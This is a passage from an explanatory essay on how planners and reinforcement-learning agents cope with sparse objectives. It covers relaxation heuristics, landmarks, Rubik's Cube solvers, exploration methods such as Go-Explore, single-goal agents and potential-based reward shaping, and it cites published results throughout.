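In practice, an engineer can give a classical planner any goal that its language can express. The planner computes a new heuristic for that goal without any training, so the engineer doesn't have to write one by hand.

The standard planning language is STRIPS, named after a planner from 1971. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. For example, driving from the depot to the crossroads adds "the van is at the crossroads" and deletes "the van is at the depot". *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner that estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring all the delete lists. In this relaxed problem, a fact that becomes true stays true. FF solves the relaxed problem and uses the number of actions in the solution as its estimate.

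Suppose a road runs from a depot through a crossroads to a village. A van starts at the depot and must take a parcel from there to the village and a crate from the village to the depot. In one action, the van can drive one stretch of road, load an item or unload an item. The objective scores 1 when both items are at their destinations and 0 otherwise. The shortest plan has eight actions: load the parcel, drive two stretches, unload the parcel, load the crate, drive two stretches back and unload the crate.

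The relaxed problem needs only six actions. Driving no longer deletes the van's old position, so after the trip out, the van counts as being in all three places. The planner can then load the crate in the village and unload it at the depot without driving the van back.

FF finds this solution in two passes. In the forward pass, it starts with the facts that are true now and repeatedly adds every fact that an available action could produce, until all the goal facts have appeared, which takes four rounds in this example. In the backward pass, it picks an action that produces each goal fact, then an action for each precondition of those actions, and so on back to the start. No action can undo another, so FF never has to reverse a choice and runs in time polynomial in the size of the description.

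At the start, the van can load the parcel or drive off without it. Loading lowers the estimate from 6 to 5. Driving off leaves it at 6, because the van would have to come back. The planner can therefore tell the two actions apart seven steps before the objective first gives a score. The estimates along the shortest plan are:

| Latest action | FF's estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6 | 8 |
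| Load the parcel | 5 | 7 |
| Drive to the crossroads | 5 | 6 |
| Drive to the village | 5 | 5 |
| Unload the parcel | 4 | 4 |
| Load the crate | 3 | 3 |
| Drive to the crossroads | 2 | 2 |
| Drive to the depot | 1 | 1 |
| Unload the crate | 0 | 0 |

The estimate stays at 5 during the drive out. In flat stretches like this, FF searches systematically around the current state until it finds a state with a lower estimate, which here is three actions away.

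This example has only 48 states, so a planner could check them all. With twenty parcels and ten places, there would be about 6.7 × 10²¹ states, but the description would have only 230 facts and fewer than 500 actions. FF computes its estimate from the description, so the time each estimate takes depends on the number of facts and actions, not the number of states.

The heuristic also does not change the objective. It affects the order in which the planner considers plans, but the utility function still gives 1 for a completed delivery and 0 for everything else, so the finished agent does not value loaded vans for their own sake.

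*The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) notes that when the relaxed problem has no solution from a state, the real problem has none either, so the planner can discard that state. With only a black-box test, the planner could never justify discarding it, because even a thousand failed rollouts from a state don't prove that the next one will fail.

FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at a planning competition in 2000. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) reports that planners that ignore delete lists had solved much larger benchmark problems than earlier general-purpose planners could. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found that the cost of the best relaxed plan is usually proportional to the true cost in the benchmarks they analysed.

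The benchmarks somewhat favored the method, though. Hoffmann and Nebel say that a planner could in principle find some plan in polynomial time for almost all of them, and that they used several of them to make design decisions. The results are good evidence that a planner can automatically exploit simple structure where it exists, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to solve.

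### Landmarks

A planner can also look for facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, which *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) calls landmarks. In the delivery problem, the van must at some point be at the crossroads and in the village, and each item must be in the van. None of these facts appears in the goal, but the planner can use them as intermediate targets.

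A planner can check whether a fact is a landmark by removing every action that produces it and seeing whether the relaxed problem still has a solution. If it doesn't, every real plan must make the fact true at some point. This test takes little compute but misses some landmarks, and an exact test would be as hard as planning.

The order in which a planner pursues its targets matters. In one example from Hoffmann and colleagues, block D sits on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. If the planner puts B on D immediately, it meets one of the two conditions but has to undo that work to free C, so counting satisfied conditions would mislead the search. Their method detects that C has to be clear at some point and suggests clearing it first.

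Hoffmann and colleagues used landmarks to split problems into small tasks, which they gave to existing planners. In eight kinds of problem, this made two versions of the planner FF consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and it made another planner, LPG, faster in about half of them. The plans were usually slightly longer.

Landmarks can reduce search time exponentially. In the ideal case given in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025), a search with b actions per step and k evenly spaced landmarks on the way to depth d, counting the goal as the last, takes time of the order of k·b^(d/k) instead of b^d. For four actions and thirty steps, a landmark every six steps reduces this figure from 1.15 × 10¹⁸ to 20,480. If landmarks keep appearing every six steps as problems get longer, search time grows only in proportion to the length. By the definitions used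 here, a planner with such landmarks is at most slower.

Chan and colleagues added landmarks to UCT, the tree-search method that gets no direction from a flat score. They set all its initial value estimates to 0 and allowed up to 200 actions per problem. In a problem with lifts and coins, plain UCT with ten rollouts per decision took 175.7 actions on average, counting failures as 200, while UCT with landmarks took 23.0. With 5,000 rollouts per decision, the difference was small, with averages of 15.2 without landmarks and 13.7 with them. In an air-travel problem, plain UCT never reached the goal, even with 5,000 rollouts. The best landmark version sometimes reached it but still averaged 187.6 actions, so landmarks don't guarantee efficient search.

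Landmarks can also make a planner perform worse. In a driving problem with frequent flat tyres, the quickest way to the first landmark leads onto a route where a flat tyre can strand the car. Plain UCT always succeeded once it had 200 rollouts per decision, while the landmark versions never succeeded more than 47 per cent of the time. Overall, landmarks significantly improved UCT on 25 of 29 problems without dead ends, but on only 11 of 29 problems in domains with dead ends.

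### The limits of reading the goal

Probably no planner can efficiently derive guidance from every declared goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. Researchers expect that no efficient algorithm exists for these hardest problems, though nobody has proved this.

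Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander's proof translates the steps of an arbitrary memory-limited computation into actions, so a planner that could solve every such problem quickly could also quickly find the outcome of any such computation. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that it is unknown whether planning is NP-complete when each action has only one precondition and one effect.

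Bylander's results also explain why relaxed problems are quick to solve. A problem can be PSPACE-complete only if actions can make facts false. If actions only add facts and their preconditions only require facts to be true, a planner can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. FF's relaxed problem has this form because it ignores the effects that make facts false. Those effects are what make planning so hard in general, so the estimate can be poor when they matter. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, and FF uses a relaxed plan that may not be the shortest.

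This method gets no guidance from the description of a theorem, even though the theorem is a declared goal and the rules of inference are actions with readable preconditions and effects. Proving a lemma never makes an earlier lemma false, so there are no deletions to ignore and the relaxed problem is the same as the original. The polynomial bound doesn't help either, because it assumes a fixed list of facts, and a prover can derive an unlimited number of statements.

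A different limit applies when the planner must find the shortest plan. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, study A\*, the standard algorithm for that purpose, with an imaginary heuristic whose estimate is never wrong by more than a small constant. In their Gripper problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls there are about 10 million reachable states. A\* has to examine half of them (5,046,269) if the heuristic underestimates by one step, and all but 34 if it underestimates by three.

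The robot can carry the balls in almost any order, so nearly every state lies on a shortest plan or close to one. A\* must rule out a shorter plan through each of these states, and the number of states more than doubles with each extra ball. But FF, which accepts any plan that works, solves the whole set of Gripper benchmarks in a few milliseconds. The theorem therefore matters little for an objective that gives full marks for any valid proof or completed delivery, though it would matter if only the shortest proof or delivery got full marks.

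### Starting from the solved Rubik's Cube

The Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and only one is solved. A learner that starts from scrambled cubes and turns faces at random will practically never receive a reward. But the learner's builder knows what the solved cube looks like and can undo any turn by turning the same face the other way. The builder can therefore scramble a solved cube, record the turns, and get a solution by undoing them in reverse order.

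McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, used this to train a network called DeepCube. They repeatedly scrambled a solved cube and collected the positions along the way. For each position x, they tried all 12 quarter-turns and computed a target for the network's estimate V:

```
target(x) = max over turns a of [ R(x after a) + V(x after a) ]
```

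The reward R is 1 for the solved cube and −1 for every other position. The network also learned to predict which turn gave the maximum.

When the cube is one turn from solved, one turn earns 1 and the other eleven earn −1, so the network gets useful feedback in the first round of training. Once it has learned those positions, it can evaluate positions two turns away, then three. If the solved cube counts as 0, the correct values are 1 at one turn, 0 at two turns, −1 at three, and so on. Some training positions are always one turn from solved, so the network avoids the all-zero fixed point that traps a learner without successes. Training was sometimes unstable until McAleer and colleagues gave more weight to positions near the solved state.

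The network trained for 44 hours on about 8 billion positions, counting repeats. That is at most one in every 5 billion possible positions, so it had to generalise to nearly every test cube. McAleer and colleagues then used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search on 640 cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns. The search solved all of them, with a median solution of 30 moves and a median time of about 10 minutes.

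Kociemba's solver, which uses human knowledge of the cube's mathematics, also solved every cube, each in less than a second. DeepCube's solutions were as short or shorter in 55 per cent of cases. DeepCube therefore replaced the human knowledge with learning from the goal state, but it was much slower. It also rediscovered a trick that expert solvers use, which is to make a turn, make a different one, then undo the first. The 14 three-turn sequences it used most often all had this form.

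*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) does without both the reward and the value estimate. Its network takes a scrambled cube and predicts the last turn of the scramble. To solve a cube, the program reverses the predicted turn and repeats, keeping a set of the most probable routes so far. This works because a particular random scramble of N turns has a probability of about 1/12ᴺ. Each short route to a position is therefore much likelier than each long one, so the predictions tend to favour short solutions.

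Takano tested the method on 1,000 cubes. It solved them all when it kept at least 128 routes at each step. With the largest setting, 262,144 routes, the average solution took 21.26 moves, compared with 20.64 for the shortest possible, and 69.6 per cent of the solutions were optimal. DeepCubeA, the successor to DeepCube, averaged 21.35 moves after training on five times as many examples. On this puzzle, the known goal state and the rules for turning the faces were enough for learning, without the sparse score.

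Lin and Liang (2024), in *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling*, trained a solver without sampling outwards from the solved cube. They took random walks from scrambled cubes and used them to train a network to estimate how many turns separate any two positions. On a test set, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true distances. They then trained a second network to choose turns, rewarding it according to the estimated distance from its current position to the solved cube. The solver solved over 99.4 per cent of 50,000 test cubes without search.

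This method replaces the sparse score with an estimate of the distance to the goal state, but that state must still be known because the distance network takes it as an input. Lin and Liang tested the method only on the 2×2×2 cube, which has about 3.7 million positions when whole-cube rotations don't count as different. Random play could solve a puzzle this small within millions of moves, so the result is not yet strong evidence about goals that random play would never reach. Lin and Liang expect the full-sized cube to need a much larger network.

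### What working backwards requires

DeepCube and Takano's solver need a goal state that the builder can write down and moves that the builder can reverse. Takano names both requirements as limits of his method and adds that it may fail when chance affects the results of moves. The training scrambles also have to reach as far from the goal as the problems the program will face. For the cube this is easy, because mathematicians have proved that 26 quarter-turns are enough to solve any position. When the maximum distance is unknown, Takano suggests lengthening the scrambles until the network can no longer predict the last move better than chance.

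The search for an input with a given hash meets only the first requirement. The builder knows the target, but cryptographers designed the function so that nobody has a practical way to reverse it.

With an open theorem, the builder can reverse each inference step but doesn't have the finished state, a complete proof. Applying rules at random from the axioms would produce true statements with proofs, but almost none of them would prove the theorem. There is also no equivalent of the 26-turn bound, so the builder doesn't know how far to go.

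Many practical goals have a similar problem. A builder can describe a finished steelworks, but training backwards from it would require a simulator that can start in that state and step back through construction. FF-style heuristics need a world model that explicitly lists each action's preconditions and effects. A neural network that only predicts the next state has no such lists, so the planner can't match even a clearly declared goal against the effects of actions.

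### Harder or slower?

For declared goals in a world with explicit rules, sparsity alone doesn't make a competent planner harder to build. When relaxation or landmarks track real progress, sparsity may barely slow the planner, which keeps exactly the objective its builder gave it. Bylander's theorem means that some declared goals are beyond any practical planner, but the strong orthogonality thesis already allows for those in its tractability proviso.

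The description of a black-box goal gives the planner no guidance. If success could be anywhere, the planner faces the same problem as in the one-leaf tree, and the agent is harder to build by this route. Some of these cases become tractable when the goal state is known and the moves are reversible, as with the cube. Otherwise the builder needs a source of guidance other than the goal. An open theorem poses nearly the same problem even though its goal is fully declared, because neither relaxation nor backward training can turn its statement into a measure of progress.

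## Can exploration reach rare states without any hint?

Suppose an agent faces two problems, each with twenty steps and two possible moves per step. The first is a lock with a row of twenty positions. At each position, one move takes the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start for a new attempt. The agent can see its position, and it scores 1 for getting past the last one and 0 otherwise. The second is a 20-bit password. The agent enters one bit per step and scores 1 if all twenty are right and 0 otherwise.

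An agent that moves at random needs about a million attempts (2²⁰) on average to open the lock or guess the password. If it keeps a record of its moves and prefers the ones it hasn't tried, it opens the lock within 21 attempts, because there are only 20 wrong moves and each uses up one attempt. The record helps much less with the password, because each wrong guess rules out only one password, so no method can average fewer than about half a million guesses.

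The two objectives are equally sparse, but the lock has far fewer states. It has a million possible move sequences but only 21 states, counting the open one. In the password problem, every partial password is a new state, so there are about two million. An explorer's work grows with the number of states it can tell apart, while a blind search's work grows with the number of possible sequences. The lock has the same structure as the Chain, so a simple explorer opens it almost at once, even though standard tree search does poorly on it.

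### Rewards for novelty

A designer can turn the preference for untried moves into a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple version adds β/√N to the reward on the Nth visit to a state, where β sets the size of the bonus, so the bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus on the first. The learner then receives nonzero rewards before its first success, so its value estimates can move away from the all-zero fixed point.

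Counting stops working when the agent's input is an image of the screen, because almost every image differs from all earlier ones in some pixel. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. One neural network, with fixed random weights, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict those numbers. The second network's error is low for images like the ones it has trained on and high for unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

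Researchers have mostly compared exploration methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple, collects keys and opens doors. Most actions score nothing, and one bad jump can cost a life. UCT, the standard tree search, scores 0, according to *Go-Explore* (2019). In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an agent that explored only through occasional random actions did poorly, while agents with novelty bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The best, which used estimated visit counts, reached 5,000 within 200 million frames. Burda and colleagues believed their method was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

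A novelty bonus can also distract an agent. If the environment contains a television showing static, every frame is new and unpredictable, so the agent can keep collecting bonuses by watching it. One remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error, since the agent can't get better at predicting static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests such a method, which made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. It also states that most novelty methods fail to score on the game at all. This is hard to reconcile with the consistent 2,500 points in the 2019 benchmark, unless the underlying agent and the length of training matter about as much as the bonus.

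### Return first, then explore

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) proposed two reasons why agents with novelty bonuses get stuck. An agent may forget how to reach a promising area once it has used up the bonuses on the way there (detachment), or it may fail to get back because it keeps exploring during the journey (derailment). For example, if an agent knows all the right moves for a lock with 100 positions but makes a wrong one 5 per cent of the time to explore, it reaches the end in only 0.6 per cent of attempts.

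Their algorithm, Go-Explore, separates the journey from the exploring. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it, usually by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. Add any new kinds of state to the archive, along with the best route to each.

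To decide what counts as new, Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse image and groups screens whose coarse images match. The routes it finds are fixed lists of actions, so they would fail if the game responded slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy to handle random disturbances. Training starts near the end of a successful route and moves the starting point back as the policy improves, much as DeepCube learned outwards from the solved cube.

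The mean scores on Montezuma's Revenge, as Ecoffet and colleagues report them, were:

| Player | Mean score | What the program had besides the screen and the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Best earlier program | 11,618 | |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 | Saved game states |
| Go-Explore without saved states | 97,728 | Room, position, keys and level |
| Go-Explore with both | 1,731,645 | Saved game states; room, position, keys and level |

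The human world record was 1.2 million. On another game, Pitfall, Go-Explore with shrunken screens averaged 6,954 points, while no earlier program had scored any points under the same rules.

Much of the highest score comes from people telling the program which differences between situations matter. Of two versions that both used saved states, the one that grouped situations by room, position, keys and level scored about 40 times as high. Those features contain no instructions for winning, but they reduce a vast number of screens to a modest number of situations, which makes rare states easier to reach.

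Go-Explore also works on a sparser objective than the game's. In a simulated robot task, an arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only when the object arrived. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same grouping of states as Go-Explore also found none, although it had 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, including two behind latched doors, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

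Later work has reduced the need for hand-made features. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run copies of the environment in parallel, each taking a short burst of random actions. Copies that die restart from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the one in the least familiar state. Ties are common when rewards are sparse, so unfamiliarity often determines the restart point. The method found high-scoring routes with about a tenth of the interactions that standard novelty bonuses need, and the final policies set records on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall for methods without game-specific knowledge. It still relies on saved states, and designers can specify what counts as dying, such as a robot flipping onto its back.

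*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that does not use saved states. Wayfarer looks for features of its experience that change slowly as it plays, which tend to separate regions with few connections between them. For each feature, it trains one skill to increase the feature and another to decrease it. It discovers these skills without the score, but uses the score to learn when to use them. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, Wayfarer achieved the best results so far on a set of ten hard games, with some of its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge.

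### One goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained an agent without a reward, a novelty bonus or an archive. They gave it one observation of the state they wanted, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and had it try to reach that state in every attempt.

The method slightly modifies contrastive reinforcement learning. It trains two networks. The first, φ, turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, and the second, ψ, turns a possible future state into another list of 64 numbers. The product φ(s,a)·ψ(f), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, should be high if the agent is likely to reach state f after taking action a in state s.

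The training data come from the agent's own attempts, whether or not they succeed. For a given state and action, the program picks a state that really did come later in the same attempt and mixes it with a batch of other states from the agent's experience. The networks learn to give the true future state the highest product. A third network, the policy, learns to choose actions that make the product with the goal's list as high as possible:

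```
choose a to maximise  φ(s,a) · ψ(goal)
```

These networks, unlike a value function that predicts reward, can learn from failed attempts because every attempt provides data on which states follow which. That doesn't by itself explain why the agent would head for the goal, since the data doesn't include the goal state until the first success. Liu and colleagues expected the networks' predictions about the goal to be worthless until then, and thought a range of easier practice goals would work better.

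They tested the method on four tasks with five random seeds each. In three of them, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to move through a spiral maze. They first measured how often random actions would succeed. Random actions never reached the goal in 600,000 attempts (75 million steps) at each robot task or in 400,000 attempts (40 million steps) at the maze.

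| Task | Random attempts without a success | Attempts before the agent's first success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

If 600,000 random attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1 in 200,000 (at 95 per cent confidence). On each of the four tasks, the agent therefore reached its first success at least eleven times sooner than random actions would, and the true factor could be far larger.

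The agent learned skills in stages before it had ever succeeded at the task. On the robot tasks, it first learned to move the arm, then to push the object, then to pick it up. Some of what it did had no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Agents trained with different random seeds also learned different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and dropped it gently.

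The same algorithm did worse when it practised on goals that people had chosen to range from easy to hard. Several other methods rarely reached the goal, including one that received a dense reward for partial progress. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had solved these tasks with dense rewards, so the dense-reward method in this comparison was probably not the best available, which weakens the comparison.

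### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues could not explain their result. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues propose that the agent behaves as if it were rewarded for every state whose list of numbers resembles the goal's, and that training steadily removes that resemblance from places where the agent has looked for the goal and not found it.

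The first half follows from how the networks learn. If training makes φ(s,a) match the average of ψ over the states that follow, then choosing actions that maximise φ(s,a)·ψ(goal) is the same as maximising the discounted sum of ψ(s)·ψ(goal) over the states the agent passes through. The similarity between a state and the goal therefore acts as a dense reward that nobody designed.

At the start of training, all states have nearly the same list, so they all resemble the goal. A simplified calculation shows why this resemblance then fades. Treat each list as an arrow of length 1, with a component c in the direction of the goal's arrow and the rest in a direction of its own, so that c measures the state's resemblance to the goal. Once training has aligned a state with its true future, their dot product is 1, while the dot product of two unrelated states is c². The two cases are easiest to distinguish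 when the gap between them, 1 − c², is largest. The gap is 0.36 at c = 0.8 and 1 at c = 0, so training pushes c towards 0.

This training doesn't include states the agent hasn't visited, so they keep more of their original resemblance to the goal, and the agent heads for them next. When the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a true future of the states on the way to it. Those states come to resemble it again, and the agent follows the same path in later attempts. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this resemblance fades in visited states under idealised conditions, including a fixed list for the goal and a symmetric start. They observe in experiments, but don't prove, that states on a successful path regain it.

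To test whether the effect depends on neural networks, the researchers built a version that stores a list of 16 numbers for each state in a table, and gave it the rules for how moves change the state. This agent still explored well in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. Before the first success, the states it visited most often became less like the goal than other states, and afterwards they became more like it. When the researchers replaced the lists with a single stored number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples and ended with a low success rate. The lists evidently matter because the states share a small set of numbers, so learning about one pair of states also affects others. With three disks, the puzzle has only 27 positions, so the test is good evidence about the mechanism but little evidence of how far it scales.

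In other experiments, the researchers changed the lists directly. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent visited the patch often and made detours to it even on successful trips. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided it and found another way. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

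An agent that seeks resemblance to a goal may also waste less effort than one that seeks novelty. Bastankhah and colleagues added a source of random noise to one of the four rooms and compared their agent with one that used random network distillation. The novelty seeker visited 91 per cent of states and spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal seeker. The goal seeker visited 36 per cent of states and succeeded at least as often. In another test, they added a direction of movement that did not help reach the goal. The goal seeker visited 40 per cent of 1,331 cells, compared with 65 per cent for the novelty seeker. Only 121 of the 1,331 cells lay in the plane containing both the start and the goal, so even the goal seeker explored at least 400 useless cells.

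### What the single goal leaves out

The agent receives no reward, but its goal serves as a hint. The goal is an observation in the same form as every other state the agent sees, so the networks can compare it with those states from the first attempt. A builder can easily supply such an observation for placing a block in a bin, but not for a black-box objective or for an open theorem, whose goal state is an unknown proof. The method also doesn't apply to objectives with no final state, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

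The agent pursues a single goal only when collecting data. During training, its policy also practises choosing actions for many other goals, drawn from states the agent has already visited. Liu and colleagues tested a version that trained the policy only on the one hard goal, and it performed worse. Even in that version, φ and ψ learned about the whole range of states in the agent's experience. Like other goal-conditioned agents, the finished policy takes a goal as an input, which its builder can permanently set to the hard goal. The experiment shows that an agent can become competent without a score while always trying for one target, but not that it can do so while learning only about that target.

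Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the table-based version of the method may still have to search every state before it finds the goal. They expect neural networks to do better, because a failure in one place also makes nearby places look less like the goal. That assumption is sensible in a maze but wrong for the password, where the correct answer differs by one bit from twenty incorrect ones. An explorer that ruled out the neighbours of its failures would be as likely to discard the right password as any other.

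Liu and colleagues also gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze. The agent tried to reach it, got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored. In the table-based version, an agent with an unreachable goal eventually covered the maze and then wandered at random indefinitely. Neither agent had a way to determine that its goal was unreachable.

### When mistakes are permanent

All these agents learned in games and simulations, where they could try again after failing. Theories of reinforcement learning often rely on a similar assumption, called ergodicity, that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens without this assumption.

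Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour eventually in every environment a computer could simulate. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one, called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. They prove that any such agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, by which they mean it has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself.

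The proof depends on a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose it gives up on some course of action after n attempts. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen but in which one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would never find that reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. To guarantee optimality, it has to keep repeating every course of action forever, including those that might destroy it. If each repetition has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 of them is about 0.7 per cent.

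The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields near-maximum reward forever. A sparse objective that gave its reward permanently after one success would break that assumption. But according to Cohen and colleagues, the existing agents with this guarantee try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, the idealised agent with an interchangeable goal, may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the reward it would give up. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the date will ever come. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the date will never come.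 Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so it never tries again, even if the date is the next day.

If an agent's only objective is sparse, no safe alternative to a dangerous experiment scores above 0. The agent therefore risks losing only the chance to make later attempts.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert, and asks for help less often as it learns. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor. That guarantee is of little use for a goal no mentor has reached. Having the agent explore in a simulator avoids the danger of exploring in the real world, provided the simulator models the rare state accurately. The danger hardly arises in mathematics, since a failed proof uses up only computing time.

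Sparsity makes the agent slower to build when the route to a rare state passes through situations the agent can recognise and a failure in one place is informative about others. Exploration can also leave the objective unchanged. Go-Explore trains its final policy on the game's own score, and the single-goal agent aims at exactly the state its builder chose. A novelty bonus does change the objective, because the agent pursues a mixture of score and novelty for as long as the bonus lasts.

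Objectives like the password stay harder to build an agent for by this route, however cleverly the agent explores. An open theorem is closer to the password than to the lock unless the agent can tell which new results matter. Arithmetic has plenty of unfamiliar true statements, and a prover that looked only for new results could use its whole budget adding larger and larger pairs of numbers.

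## Does adding intermediate rewards change the goal?

When an agent can't find a rare state by exploring, its builder can add intermediate rewards for getting closer to it, a method called shaping. A theorem from 1999 identifies a kind of shaping that leaves the best plan unchanged. The theorem doesn't establish what goal a trained network will learn, and agents in several experiments learned the wrong goal even without intermediate rewards.

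### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of an early failure. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

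A corridor of five squares is enough to reproduce the mistake. The agent starts on square 1 and moves one square left or right at each step. Only reaching square 5 gives a reward, which is 1, and it ends the attempt. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth (a discount factor of γ = 0.9). An agent that walks straight to square 5 gets the reward on its fourth move, after three steps of delay, so this plan is worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

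Suppose the builder adds 0.5 for every move to the right and no penalty for moves to the left. The table compares three plans under the original reward, under this bonus, and under a safer kind of shaping:

| Plan | Original reward | With 0.5 per move right | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to square 5 | 0.729 | 2.45 | −0.271 |
| Step back once on the way | 0.590 | 2.48 | −0.410 |
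| Walk to square 4, then pace between 3 and 4 forever | 0 | 3.08 | −1 |

The bonus reverses the order of the plans, and the best plan is now never to finish. In the last column, every plan's value is exactly 1 less than its original value, so the plans keep their original order.

### The theorem and its proof

The last column uses a method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The builder chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

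```
F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the builder chooses. A short proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

```
      [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)]
 + γ  [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]
 + γ² [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]
 + …
 = γᵀ Φ(s at step T) − Φ(s₀)
```

The first line adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on, so only the first and last terms of this telescoping sum remain. If the path continues forever and Φ is bounded, the last term, γᵀΦ, shrinks to zero. If the path ends, the builder sets Φ to 0 in the final state. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of plans can't change.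 This holds even when outcomes are random, because the sum is the same for every path that a policy might produce.

In the corridor, each square's potential in the table is its number, except that square 5 has potential 0. The first three moves to the right give rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The last gives 1 for reaching the goal minus square 4's potential of 4, for a total of −3. The discounted sum of these rewards is −0.271, which equals 0.729 − Φ(1).

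The potential must be 0 in final states, or the added rewards can change which behavior is best. Suppose square 1 also has a hatch that ends the attempt without a reward, and the builder gives the hatch a potential of 2. An agent that drops through it keeps an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 0.729 it could earn by walking to the goal. In a review of the subject, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that a learned potential won't necessarily equal 0 in final states, so the builder has to set it to 0 there.

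Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a shaping reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. Builders who know something about the environment or the learner can sometimes use other forms safely.

### A good potential is a good heuristic

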